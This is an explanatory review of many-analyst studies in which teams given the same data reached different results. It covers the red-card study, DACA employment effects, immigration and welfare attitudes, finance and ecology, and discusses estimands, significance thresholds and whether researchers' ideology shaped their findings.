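Analysts' prior beliefs did not clearly predict their results. The organisers asked each team leader four times how likely it was that referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Beliefs at registration, before anyone had the data, had a correlation of only 0.14 with the final estimate (95% interval −0.25 to 0.49). By the final report, the correlation was 0.43. Silberzahn and colleagues interpret the increase as people changing their minds in response to their results, which fits the order of events. With 29 teams, though, the interval for the first correlation is wide enough to include a fairly strong influence of prior belief.

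Expertise explained little of the variation in the teams' results. The organisers divided the teams into two groups by their qualifications, teaching and publications. Seven of the nine teams in the more expert group had a significant result (78%), compared with 13 of 19 in the other group (68%). One fewer significant result in the more expert group would have nearly eliminated that gap, and one more would have about doubled it. The median estimate was 1.39 in the more expert group and 1.30 in the other, and the estimates were about equally scattered in both.

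Peer ratings did not explain the differences between the teams' results either. Analyses that got higher confidence ratings in the first round of feedback had a median odds ratio of 1.31, and the others had a median of 1.28. Later, analysts familiar with each technique scored the final analyses on seven possible problems, such as failing to account for repeated players. Those scores had almost no correlation with the odds ratios (0.06). This correlation could miss an effect of quality, because a flawed analysis can err in either direction. If half the bad analyses came out too high and half too low, the correlation would be zero even though quality mattered a great deal. A better test is whether poorly rated analyses had more scattered results, and in the first round they did not.

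One result in the supplement points the other way. Silberzahn and colleagues grouped the teams by whether they used few, some or many covariates, and the best-rated analysis in each group gave an estimate close to 1.40. They rightly present this as exploratory, because it rests on three numbers and they began looking for agreement after the results were in.

By the end, the analysts agreed on more than their estimates suggest. In a final survey, 78% endorsed the statement that the relationship was positive and its cause unknown. That statement got an average rating of 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.4 for the statement that referee bias was the likely cause.

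### Did the teams answer the same question?

In 2021 the sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl argued that the results varied so much mainly because the question was unclear. (Auspurg later made a similar argument in the dispute over billions of regressions described in the first section.) They identified four different questions in the teams' reports.

Some teams wanted to know whether dark-skinned players get more red cards on average, which calls for no covariates. Most were asking about discrimination, meaning whether a referee would treat two players differently if they had the same position, build and style of play but different skin tones. Answering that question requires holding constant the other things that link skin tone to red cards. Other teams wanted to predict red cards as well as possible and see whether skin tone helped, so they added anything that improved the fit,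 including goals scored. Including goals would be an error in a study of discrimination, because a sending-off cuts the time a player has to score. Some teams saw a crowd project as a chance to try unusual methods.

Silberzahn and colleagues, who organised the study, had partly conceded this point in their supplement. They note that the question did not specify whether teams should model the effect with covariates or largely without them, and they describe different philosophies among the teams.

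Auspurg and Brüderl could not test their explanation directly because few teams had stated their question clearly enough to be sorted into groups. They chose the question about discrimination and ran a multiverse analysis, which tries every combination of the options they considered reasonable. Age, height and weight could each be left out, entered as a straight line or entered as a curve. Position could be left out or divided into five or twelve categories. The model could adjust for club, for league country or for neither, and it could include or leave out the player's share of victories. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 486 logistic regressions, all with standard errors clustered by player.

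The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the 1.31 of the original 29 teams. The standard deviation of the estimates was 0.06, compared with 0.45 for the original teams, and every estimate was above 1.

Clarifying the question reduces the spread by less than the fall from 0.45 to 0.06 suggests. Leaving out only Teams 21 and 27 lowers the original standard deviation to 0.18 and removes 85% of the variance. Among the ten teams that Auspurg and Brüderl were sure had studied discrimination, the standard deviation was 0.10. This is the fairer comparison because those teams made all their own choices, while the 486 regressions vary the covariates but keep the type of model, the exclusions and the treatment of repeated players fixed. Auspurg and Brüderl acknowledge that their method leaves out differences in how people prepare and code data.

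Their explanation has a further difficulty. One of the 486 regressions has no covariates, so it answers the question about average differences, and its estimate falls within the same narrow band as the rest. Confusing that question with the one about discrimination could therefore change the result only slightly in these data. Auspurg and Brüderl trace the outlying results to teams that tried unusual methods. Those teams may have misunderstood the project's purpose, but a more precise estimand would not necessarily have stopped them from choosing a poor model.

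Fixing the question also did not settle whether the result was significant. Of the 486 estimates, 68% were significant at the 5% level, compared with 69% for the original teams. The estimates clustered around odds ratios of 1.2 and 1.3, mainly because including club as a covariate lowered the odds ratio by 0.12 on average. With the standard errors typical of these data, an odds ratio of 1.3 is significant but one of 1.2 is not. A small, well-understood disagreement over one covariate is therefore enough to change whether the result is significant. Anyone who accepts Molden's objection to club would drop that covariate and get more uniform results.

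The models could agree and still be wrong. Auspurg and Brüderl calculated that a missing variable with a correlation of 0.1 with skin tone would make the result non-significant if its partial correlation with red cards were about 0.05. They suggest minutes played, the season and how often a player commits fouls as candidates, and they think it fairly likely that data on these would make the effect vanish. The calculation does not show that, because the model they tested had a p-value of 0.019, and a modest change could push it past 0.05 while leaving most of the estimate in place. Their stronger argument is that darker-skinned players received *fewer* yellow cards, as Team 10 had also noticed. Referees have more discretion over yellow cards for ordinary fouls, so a general bias among referees should have shown up there too.

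The original authors do not appear to have published a formal reply. Posts collected by Altmetric, which tracks online mentions of research, show that Brian Nosek, one of the organisers, shared the reanalysis on Twitter and described it as a critique of how people had interpreted the study. Another commenter said the reanalysis changed nothing, because the 2018 paper's point was that the way researchers turn a question into an analysis affects the result. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment, since Silberzahn and colleagues had themselves written that translating the question from ordinary language into a statistical model led to many different assumptions. It is a weaker defence of the common interpretation that competent people cannot agree on what these data show.

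### How much the intervals overlap

Of the 29 confidence intervals, 23 contain the median estimate of 1.31. Four of the six exceptions are implausibly narrow, such as Team 7's interval of 1.70 to 1.72 and Team 15's of 1.00 to 1.03. The other two, from Teams 17 and 18, are of ordinary width, and Team 17 had removed the seven outliers.

The overlap between the teams' intervals shows that their disagreement was modest compared with the uncertainty each team already faced, but it doesn't establish that they differed only by chance. All the teams had the same players and the same red cards, so they shared most of their sampling error. Two analyses of the same data can have overlapping intervals and still disagree by more than one would expect given the data they share.

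The choice of analyst added roughly as much uncertainty to the red-card result as the sample did. On the log scale, a typical standard error in the study is about 0.11. The spread between teams is equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.10, judged from the middle half of the estimates so that the extremes do not dominate. This comparison requires an effect size and standard error from each analyst in the same units, and *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, a review of how much results vary and why, found only three many-analyst studies in the social sciences that gave them, including this one.

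For an estimated odds ratio of 1.31, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 1.06 to 1.62. Adding the spread between teams widens it to between 0.98 and 1.75, which includes an odds ratio of 1. With the smaller spread from Auspurg and Brüderl's regressions, the interval is 1.04 to 1.65. Whether the data support a link between skin tone and red cards at the usual cut-off depends on which analyses one counts. Even the narrowest interval ranges from a trivial difference to a substantial one.

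## How large the disagreement is in other fields

The red-card study covers one question, and researchers who organise such projects may favour questions on which they expect analysts to disagree. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, reduced this problem by starting from a random sample of published research. They selected 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 in journals of economics, psychology, political science and neighbouring fields, and chose one claim from each. At least five analysts, working alone, tested each claim on the original data. In all, 457 analysts completed 504 reanalyses.

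### How often a second analyst agrees

The analysts first tested the claim however they thought best and decided whether the data supported it. In 74% of the reanalyses they reached the original conclusion. In 24% they found no effect or an inconclusive result, and in 2% (11 of the 504) they found an effect in the opposite direction.

They then produced a single estimate to compare with one in the original article. Where possible, Aczel and colleagues converted these estimates to *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. Of the 396 estimates they could compare, 34% fell within 0.05 of the original and 57% within 0.20.

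Neither tolerance is a natural definition of "the same result". In the invented tutoring study, a *d* of 0.05 is about 2.3 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of 2.9. Two analysts could differ by more than this tolerance and still agree for most practical purposes. A *d* of 0.20 is about 9.2 points, so the raw gap of 8.3 points and the adjusted gap of zero would count as the same result.

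The share of studies that held up depends just as much on how "held up" is defined. Every analyst reached the original conclusion in 34 of the 100 studies, and more than half of the analysts did in 80. (It is a coincidence that 34% of the estimates also fell within 0.05.) If each analyst had a 74% chance of agreeing with the original, independently of the others, all five analysts would have agreed with it in only 22% of studies (0.74⁵), so disagreement was concentrated in some studies. Adding more analysts to each study could have lowered the figure of 34 but not raised it.

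Some features of the design probably raised agreement. Aczel and colleagues dropped studies whose published result could not be reproduced with the original method. The analysts had the original article, so its methods may have influenced theirs, and the instructions for their second task settled some analytic choices, such as whom to exclude. Other features probably lowered agreement. Every claim rested on a significant result, so a reanalysis could weaken a finding but never turn a null result into a positive one. The claims were also worded in everyday language, which left room for different interpretations, and some analysts may have wanted to find something new. It is hard to say whether these features raised or lowered agreement overall.

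Excluding values above 5, the mean estimate fell from 0.73 in the original analyses to 0.49 in the reanalyses, and the median fell from 0.43 to 0.35. The reanalysts had the same data as the original authors, so a lucky sample cannot explain the drop. The original authors may have leaned towards large effects, the reanalysts towards small ones, or both, but Aczel and colleagues cannot tell which.

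In the Max Planck Society's *Analytical method has impact on the findings*, Aczel says that the results do not cast doubt on the credibility of earlier research, but that a single analysis often hides part of the uncertainty. The claim about uncertainty follows from the figures, but the claim about credibility is harder to reconcile with a one-third drop in the mean estimate, unless the reanalysts were biased rather than the original researchers.

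Slightly under half of the conclusions from experiments held up in every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies. This fits the tutoring example, where assigning places by lottery would have made the choice of covariates matter less.

### Why a yes-or-no verdict exaggerates disagreement

When reanalysts disagreed with the original conclusion, nine times out of ten they reported no effect or an inconclusive result, and rarely an effect in the opposite direction. As the red-card regressions showed, two analysts can get almost the same numbers and still differ on whether they found an effect.

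The clearest example comes from brain imaging. In 2020, *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, by Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, reported the conclusions 70 teams drew about nine hypotheses from the same fMRI scans, which track changes in blood oxygen across the brain. The scans came from 108 people making risky decisions. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, which later reused results from 55 of the teams, describes each hypothesis as a yes-or-no question about whether a particular brain region showed significant activity related to a particular feature of the task.

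No two teams used the same workflow. *Same data, different analysts* (Gould, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), which also contains an ecology experiment discussed below, reports that about 20% of teams disagreed with the majority on the average hypothesis. The maximum possible is just under 50%. Two teams picked at random would have disagreed, on average, on at most about a third of the hypotheses.

The teams' underlying results were often much more alike than their answers. To reach a yes or no answer, a team first produces a map with a test statistic for each of many thousands of small cubes of brain tissue. It then sets a threshold that accounts for testing so many places at once, and checks whether the region contains activity above it. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found that answers varied even among teams whose maps were highly correlated. When they pooled the teams' results, they found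 a significant consensus about which regions were active. The pooled result still rests on only 108 people, though, because all 70 teams analyzed the same data.

A simple model gives a sense of how much a threshold can magnify small differences. Suppose two analysts test the same effect, and across all the samples that chance might have produced, their test statistics are normally distributed with correlation *r*. If each analysis has 50% power, the chance that one is significant and the other is not is

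arccos(*r*) / π

with the angle in radians. For a correlation of 0.8 this is 20%, and even for 0.95 it is 10%. Now suppose the effect is much stronger, so that the expected test statistic is 5 instead of 1.96. The two verdicts would then differ in fewer than one sample in 400. How often analysts' verdicts clash therefore depends heavily on how close the effect is to the threshold, as well as on how differently they work. (The correlation between brain maps runs across places in the brain, not across samples, so it cannot go straight into this formula.)

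The same problem affected the experiment on immigration and support for social policy described in the next section. In *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) point out that 25% of the experiment's estimates were significantly negative and 17% significantly positive, although 90% lay within 0.037 of zero on a standardised scale.

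Yes-or-no verdicts can also hide disagreement, since a slight effect and an enormous one both count as a yes. The brain-imaging study's main outcome was a yes or no, with no effect size, so *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* had to leave it out of its comparison.

### The spread compared with sampling error

For *Nonstandard Errors* (2024), Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues collected estimates and standard errors from 164 teams of finance researchers. The teams received 720 million trade records from 2002 to 2018 for EuroStoxx 50 futures, which track an index of large euro-area companies. For each of six features of this market, the teams chose a measure and estimated its average yearly percentage change. The organisers guaranteed co-authorship to every team that completed the project, so nobody needed a significant result to become a co-author.

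Menkveld and colleagues write each team's estimate as the sum of two parts:

estimate *j* = *e*ⱼ + *ε*ⱼ

Here *e*ⱼ is the figure that team *j*'s method would approach with unlimited data, and *ε*ⱼ is sampling error, which the ordinary standard error describes. The differences between teams in *e*ⱼ are a version of what Leamer called *M*, the uncertainty that more data cannot remove. To measure them, Menkveld and colleagues define the *nonstandard error* as the interquartile range of the teams' estimates, the width of the band that contains the middle half. They chose it because a few extreme values would dominate a standard deviation. One team estimated that market efficiency had changed by +74,491% a year, which helped pull the mean across teams to +446%, while the median was −1.1%.

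If an estimate varies normally from sample to sample, the middle half of its values spans about 1.35 standard errors. That puts the two kinds of error on the same scale:

| Yearly trend in | Median estimate | Middle half of estimates | Nonstandard error | Equivalent range from sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency (how closely prices follow a random walk) | −1.1 | −6.2 to 0.5 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
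| Realised bid-ask spread (a measure of trading costs) | 0.0 | −3.6 to 3.9 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| The same spread, on clients' orders only | 0.1 | −2.1 to 3.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Clients' share of trading volume | −3.3 | −3.5 to −2.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Share of clients' orders that are market orders | 0.0 | −0.6 to 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Clients' gross trading revenue | 0.0 | −18.2 to 3.2 | 21.4 | 13.1 |

*Percentage change per year, before any feedback. The last column is 1.35 times the median standard error that the teams reported.*

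Menkveld and colleagues use market efficiency as their main illustration. On that question, the spread between teams is twice what sampling error would produce, the highest ratio of the six questions. On the two questions about shares, the spread is smaller than the sampling error. Overall, the spread between teams and the sampling error are similar in size, as Menkveld and colleagues also report. If the two kinds of error were equal and independent, a confidence interval that allowed for both would be about 40% wider than the usual one.

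The comparison is approximate. Different methods respond differently to the same sample, so the nonstandard error includes some sampling error, and the teams' own standard errors varied enormously.

Vague questions produced more disagreement than precise ones. The meaning of "clients' share of volume" is clear, because the file marks every trade as a client's or the exchange member's own. Even so, 38 of the 164 estimates of that trend differed significantly from the median, after a strict correction for the number of teams.

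Some of the spread comes from error rather than reasonable disagreement. Suppose a measure alternates between 1 and 2 from day to day. Its daily changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25%. Multiplying that by 250 trading days gives +6,250% a year, even though the measure has no trend. About 60% of the teams averaged percentage changes from one period to the next, though many used monthly or yearly periods, which distort the result less. When Menkveld and colleagues ran the main combinations of choices themselves, averaging daily changes gave a typical trend in market efficiency of about −23,000% a year, which a competent reviewer would call a major error, while averaging yearly changes gave −4.6%.

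Teams also differed in how they interpreted the question. Comparing price movements over seconds with those over minutes nearly always showed falling market efficiency, while comparing days with months showed a rise about half the time. Trading revenue can be negative, so the sign of its change depended partly on convention. If revenue goes from −100 to −120, dividing the change by the starting value gives +20%, although clients are worse off. About a fifth of the teams kept the plus sign, and the rest reported a fall.

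Estimates varied somewhat less among better papers. The nonstandard error was a third smaller for papers that reviewers rated one standard deviation higher, and a quarter smaller for papers whose code was one standard deviation more reproducible. It also fell by 47% over three rounds of revision. Teams first received comments from two reviewers, then read the five best-rated papers, and finally could submit any figures they liked, even without code to produce them. Menkveld and colleagues find this decline encouraging, but the last two rounds invited teams to move towards other people's answers, which could make them agree more without making them more accurate.

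The teams underestimated how much their results would differ. They were offered money for accurate predictions of the standard deviation of the estimates, and their guesses were 72% too low on average. For most of the trends, the typical guess was still too low after Menkveld and colleagues trimmed the extreme estimates, so the error wasn't only due to overlooking outliers. Researchers have since given AI analysts a version of the same task (see "AI analysts given the same data also disagree").

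### What an average can hide

The two data sets in the ecology experiment show when the average of many estimates can be treated as the answer. Gould and colleagues recruited 246 analysts, in about 174 teams, to analyze one of the two.

The first data set came from an experiment on blue tits in an English wood. Researchers had moved newly hatched chicks between nests to make some broods larger and others smaller, and later measured 3,720 chicks. The teams had to determine how much competition with siblings influences growth. The second data set recorded grass cover and eucalyptus seedlings in 351 plots in Victoria, Australia, and the teams had to determine how grass cover influences the number of new seedlings.

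To compare the results, Gould and colleagues converted each one to a correlation *r* and then to *Fisher's z*:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

For small correlations *z* is almost the same as *r*, and its standard error depends only on the sample size.

Blue tit chicks with more siblings grew less, with an average *z* of −0.35, a correlation of about −0.34. Of 131 estimates (some teams supplied several), 118 were negative, 93 of them significantly, and 13 were positive, two of them significantly. The average gets the direction right, but the individual estimates ran almost continuously from −0.93 to 0.19, with a few beyond that range. The question was how much siblings matter, and these estimates support almost any answer from "hardly at all" to "a great deal". No team concluded that siblings help growth, because every team with a positive estimate also had a negative one.

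The eucalyptus average was close to zero, at −0.09 (95% interval −0.21 to 0.03), but it doesn't show how much the teams' results differed. Of the 79 estimates, 15 were significantly negative, 11 were significantly positive and 53 were not significant. The teams all used the same survey, so an unlucky sample cannot fully explain significant results in both directions. Either some standard errors were too small or the teams were measuring different things. For instance, they could count seedlings of different sizes. If grass sheltered small seedlings but deprived larger ones of resources, the average of the two effects might be close to zero even though grass affected both groups.

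However, the analysts who reached opposite conclusions may have had similar estimates. With about 300 plots, the standard error of *z* is roughly 0.06, so estimates of −0.12 and +0.12 would both be significant, and most of the eucalyptus estimates lay within 0.2 of zero. Counting the analysts' conclusions therefore overstates their disagreement, although averaging their estimates hides it because positive and negative values cancel out.

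The analysts were very divided in other respects. Gould and colleagues also asked what each model predicted for particular plots. For a plot with middling conditions, the predictions ranged from 0.04 to 44 seedlings, even after Gould and colleagues removed the most implausible values. The lowest *z* was −4.47, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.9997. Field data on seedlings could hardly produce that, so it is probably a mistake. But poor work in general does not explain the spread. At least four reviewers rated each analysis, and their ratings, unlike those in the finance study, were not strongly related to how far a result lay from the average.

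### The studies side by side

The four studies measured disagreement in different units, so their figures for spread cannot be ranked directly.

| Study | Analysts and question | Spread | Share with opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aczel and colleagues | 457 analysts; 100 published claims in the social and behavioural sciences | 34% of estimates within 0.05 *d* of the original, 57% within 0.20 | 2% of conclusions |
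| Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues | 70 teams; nine yes-or-no questions about brain activity | on average, 20% of teams against the majority | not available from yes-or-no answers |
| Menkveld and colleagues | 164 teams; six yearly trends in a futures market | middle half of estimates 0.8 to 21.4 percentage points wide | under 10% for clients' share of volume; 25% to 50% for market efficiency; about half for the other four |
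| Gould and colleagues, blue tits | 131 estimates; do siblings slow growth? | *z* from −1.55 to 0.38 | 10% (2% significantly) |
| Gould and colleagues, eucalyptus | 79 estimates; does grass affect seedlings? | *z* from −4.47 to 0.39, mostly within 0.2 of zero | 14% significantly positive, 19% significantly negative |

*"Opposite" means opposite to the original conclusion in the first row and to the typical estimate elsewhere.*

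The last column varies mainly with how far the typical estimate is from zero. Aczel and colleagues started from claims with significant support, and reversals were rare. Four of the finance trends had a median estimate of about zero, so roughly half of the estimates for each had to fall on either side, however careful the teams were. For clients' share of volume, the typical estimate was a fall of 3.3% a year, and fewer than one team in ten found a rise. An analyst who wants a result with a particular sign can therefore find one most easily where the effect is small or absent. Where the effect is clear, as with the blue tits, the analyst has much more room to choose its size than its direction.

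## Why teams given the same data disagree

The teams in a many-analyst study start from the same data, so their results can differ only because of what they do with it. They might understand the question differently, prepare the data differently, make different small choices about the model, or lean towards an answer they already believe. Two large experiments help distinguish these explanations. In one, economists did the same task three times under increasingly strict instructions. In the other, 73 teams tested whether immigration weakens public support for the welfare state, and researchers still disagree about whether the teams' politics affected their results.

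### One sentence, several quantities

Analysts can test the claim that immigration reduces support for the welfare state by estimating different quantities, which can have opposite signs. Suppose immigrants rise from 5% to 6% of the population in one country while support for welfare falls from 60% to 59%. In a second country, immigrants rise from 15% to 16% while support falls from 70% to 69%. An analyst who follows each country over time correctly finds that an extra point of immigration goes with one point less support. An analyst who compares the two countries in the same year finds, also correctly, that it goes with one point more.

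In *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), Ian Lundberg, Rebecca Johnson and Brandon Stewart argue that researchers often choose a statistical model first and let it determine what they measure. They recommend starting with the estimand, which consists of a quantity for each person or country, such as the change in support that one more point of immigration would cause, and the population over which to average it. The researcher then states the assumptions that connect this quantity to the available data and chooses a method last.

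Working in that order shows where analysts disagree. If two analysts have different estimands, more statistics will not settle the disagreement, because they have to decide which quantity the theory concerns. If they share an estimand but make different assumptions, they need outside knowledge, for instance about whether unemployment drives both immigration and attitudes to welfare. Agreeing on the estimand would have prevented the clash in the two-country example, but the analysts would still have had to choose which years to include and how to code a missing answer.

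### The same task three times

In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues (2025) removed freedoms one at a time to find out which matter most. They asked economists to use data from a large annual census survey to estimate the effect of Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) on the chance of working full-time. DACA is a US programme, begun in 2012, that lets some undocumented immigrants who arrived as children live and work in the country. Anyone who finished was eligible for co-authorship and, while funds lasted, $2,000, whatever they found. Of the 146 teams that finished, 145 produced usable results.

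In the first stage, teams could use any design. In the second, the organisers defined exactly who counted as affected by DACA and who belonged in the comparison group, and told teams to compare how the two groups' employment changed after 2012. In the third, teams followed the same instructions using data the organisers had already cleaned.

| | Free design | Shared design | Shared design, cleaned data |
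|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the middle half of estimates | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Standard deviation of estimates | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Median estimate | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Median standard error | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Share of estimates that were significant | 78% | 60% | 64% |
| Width of the middle half of sample sizes (people) | 295,187 | 29,144 | about 0 |

*Estimates and standard errors are in percentage points. The first row gives more weight to precise estimates; the others do not.*

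The middle of the distribution narrowed only in the third stage. Specifying the design made the samples much more alike but did not bring the estimates closer together.

Teams disagreed partly because most did not follow the definition exactly. Huntington-Klein and colleagues compared each team's code with the instructions. They report in the text that 20% to 25% of teams matched exactly, but their breakdown by field gives 47 of 145, or 32%. Some departures were tiny, such as including people who arrived at 16 when the limit was under 16. Others were mistakes. The instructions asked for people who had finished high school or were veterans, but four teams selected non-veterans instead of veterans, probably because they misread the survey's codes. Teams that matched the definition exactly were more likely to report the larger effects that became typical in the third stage.

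The second stage is therefore a poor test of whether a clear question produces agreement. Although the question was stated clearly, about two thirds of the teams answered a slightly different one. The stage also made two changes at once, specifying both the groups to compare and how to compare them. And the original question was already fairly precise, so there may have been little confusion to remove.

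The third-stage result also needs caution. The organisers had planned to test whether the variance of the estimates fell, and found no significant drop. A few extreme results dominate the variance, and these persisted with cleaned data. One team reported that DACA lowered full-time work by 81 percentage points, and another reported an increase of 65 points. Every team also did the stages in the same order, so practice may have helped narrow the middle of the distribution.

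Cleaning the data also moved the typical answer from 3.2 points to 5.0. If the organisers' file follows their instructions correctly, many teams in the second stage made errors in the same direction, so the median of their results was misleading.

Teams disagreed more about significance even as their estimates became closer. Two teams picked at random would have disagreed about whether the effect was significant 34% of the time in the first stage and 46% in the third. The shared design used fewer people, which raised the standard errors and put more results near the significance threshold. In the third stage, the choice of estimation method, survey weights and type of standard error explained 2% of the variation in the estimates but 34% of the variation in whether they were significant.

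If skill or beliefs consistently led some teams to find large effects, their estimates in one stage should have predicted those in the next. But the correlation was only 0.20 between the first and second stages and 0.08 between the second and third. A few extreme estimates could hide a stronger link, but the two organisers also separately analyzed the researchers' backgrounds, using very different methods, and neither found that background or experience strongly predicted the results.

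### 1,253 models of immigration and welfare

For *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test the claim that immigration reduces public support for social policy. Most of the researchers were sociologists or political scientists, and 83% had taught data analysis. Breznau and colleagues catalogued every choice the teams made to try to explain why they disagreed.

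The teams received surveys from 31 countries, with up to five waves between 1985 and 2016. Six questions asked whether the government should be responsible for things such as jobs, health care, pensions and housing. The data included immigration both as a *stock* (immigrants' share of the population) and as a *flow* (net migration). Each team first reproduced part of a 2014 study by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan, which had mostly found no effect. It then designed its own analysis and submitted a plan before running it. Every researcher on a team that finished became a co-author, regardless of the result.

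One team decided that the data could not test the claim and stopped. Another could not get its models to produce results. The remaining 71 teams submitted 1,253 models, from one to 124 each, and no two models were identical. The estimates included many significant results in both directions. Some teams drew separate conclusions about stock and flow, so there were 89 conclusions in total. The teams rejected the claim in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and said in 12 that the data could not test it.

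Breznau and colleagues identified 166 distinct decisions behind the models and used the 107 that at least three teams had made. The choices about data and models explained 2.6% of the variance in the estimates. The researchers' expertise, beliefs and attitudes explained at most another 1.2%. Conditions that the organisers had assigned explained a little more, leaving 95.2% unexplained. Breznau and colleagues attributed this remainder to "idiosyncratic" decisions, too small for researchers to notice or report.

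Variance that a regression leaves "unexplained" can still come from the analysts' decisions. A computer that runs the same complete specification on the same data will normally return the same estimate, so the decisions must in principle explain nearly all the variance. A regression can miss this when choices matter only in combination. Suppose an analyst makes two choices, each between options A and B, and the estimate is +0.05 if both choices have the same letter and −0.05 otherwise. Each option then has an average estimate of zero, so a regression that considers the choices separately will explain none of the variance, even though the two together completely determine the estimate.

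The 107 decisions form 5,671 pairs and nearly 200,000 sets of three, far too many to distinguish using 1,253 models. Breznau and colleagues searched through more than a million regressions that included pairs of choices, but each could include at most seven pairs. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) cites a later simulation study, co-written by Breznau, which found that no single choice mattered much but that combinations explained much of the meaningful variation.

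### How much of the 95% is disagreement between teams

Mathur and colleagues objected that there was little variation to explain, because nearly all the estimates were close to zero. They calculated that removing sampling error would shrink the range containing 90% of the effects from ±0.037 to ±0.014 standard deviations. If both distributions are roughly bell-shaped, sampling error accounts for about 86% of the variance.

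That figure is probably too high. Corrections of this kind usually assume that each estimate has its own sampling error, but these teams used the same surveys and so shared much of that error. Still, teams that used different countries or years had partly separate errors, and no list of decisions would have predicted those errors well.

Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023), in *Reply to Mathur et al*, agreed that they should have paid more attention to effect sizes. They added that the teams had also relied on statistical significance. The share of a team's results that were statistically significant predicted its conclusion better than anything else they measured.

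Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, argued that the estimates being compared had different estimands, meaning they measured different quantities. Most teams ran each of the six survey questions against both stock and flow, which produced 12 estimates of 12 different quantities. Much of the variation was therefore within individual teams' results. Brady and Finnigan's original article contained 174 estimates with a similarly broad range.

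Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, put the variance between teams at 11.2% of the total, which they considered substantial because it lay behind the teams' conflicting conclusions. The original analysis had left 82.4% of this between-team variance unexplained, or only about 9% of the total. That figure measures the unexplained disagreement between teams better than the headline 95.2%. Breznau and Rinke also wrote that nobody yet knew whether more precise estimands would greatly reduce the spread. The DACA experiment has since shown that written definitions are not enough if teams implement them differently.

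### Did the teams' politics matter?

The 2022 analysis found no significant link between researchers' attitudes and their results, but Borjas and Breznau found one when they reanalyzed the same data. Before the original analysis began, each researcher had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed, on a scale from 0 to 6. Borjas and Breznau called a team pro-immigration if more than half its members chose 5 or 6, and anti-immigration if at least one member chose 1 or 2 (nobody chose 0).

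| Team's stance | Teams | Average estimate | Adjusted difference from moderate teams | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-immigration | 31 | 0.014 | 0.027 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | – | 0.35 |
| Anti-immigration | 9 | −0.019 | −0.057 | 0.03 |

*An estimate of 0.01 means that one more percentage point of immigrants raises public support for social programmes by one point. Other participants rated quality without seeing the results.*

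The raw gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams is 0.033. Adjusting for the researchers' disciplines, skills, experience and team size raises it to 0.085 (standard error 0.031). In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI analysts the same question. They report a gap of 0.028 among 42 human teams with a stated stance, which is close to the raw gap, though Borjas and Breznau's definitions give 40 such teams.

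Borjas and Breznau trace most of the adjusted gap to five choices: whether to combine the survey questions, whether to use stock or flow, whether to model countries and years as separate levels, whether to include every country, and whether to include the 2016 survey. Teams used 58 combinations of these choices. Borjas and Breznau averaged the estimates from the models that used each combination, and differences between these averages accounted for 68% of the gap, or 54% with another measure of stance.

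This calculation is partly circular, because if only one team used a combination, the "expected" estimate for it is that team's own average. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest, so the data cannot show what a moderate team would have found with the same choices.

### Why earlier analyses found little effect of belief

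Borjas and Breznau say the problem is that the 2022 regression held design choices constant while testing the effect of attitudes. If attitudes affect results through those choices, holding the choices constant hides the effect, just as adjusting for attendance could hide an effect in the tutoring study.

That objection to the regression is sound, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Breznau and colleagues also compared attitudes directly with each team's average estimate, without holding any choices constant, and found no significant correlation. The later paper differs in other ways, including how it constructs the outcome, weights the models and adjusts for discipline.

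Small samples could also hide an effect. If belief and result had a true correlation of 0.3, a study with 29 teams, like the red-card experiment, would detect it only about 35% of the time. With 71 teams, the chance rises to 72%. Asking for plans in advance may also have weakened the effect, since a team that keeps to its plan cannot choose a model because of the result it gives. But the teams had already worked with some of the data when they submitted their plans, and they were free to change them.

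Poor modelling does not easily explain why the two groups' results leaned in opposite directions. Both groups received lower quality scores than the moderates, but low quality alone would scatter the results, not align them with each team's politics. Weighting the models by quality left the finding unchanged. The scores may also partly reflect a preference for conventional methods, because reviewers saw only descriptions of the models.

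Self-selection is harder to rule out. The researchers volunteered, chose their teammates and came with their own views, so something else, such as their training, may have shaped both their politics and their methods. Adjusting for broad disciplines accounts for training only crudely. Some researchers may also have concealed anti-immigration views from the organisers. With only nine anti-immigration teams, misclassifying a few could affect the result, although comparing the pro-immigration teams with all the others gave a similar one.

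### A finding that may depend on four teams

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published figures but concluded that the effect was not robust. Their main objection concerns four teams that produced 80 estimates in total. The adjustment for discipline compares teams within the same category, and each of these teams was alone in its category, so their results contributed nothing to the estimated effect of ideology. The four teams' results ran against the hypothesis, and the effect was no longer significant once Auspurg and Brüderl recoded the disciplines to include them. It also disappeared when they used the outcome and weights from the 2022 study.

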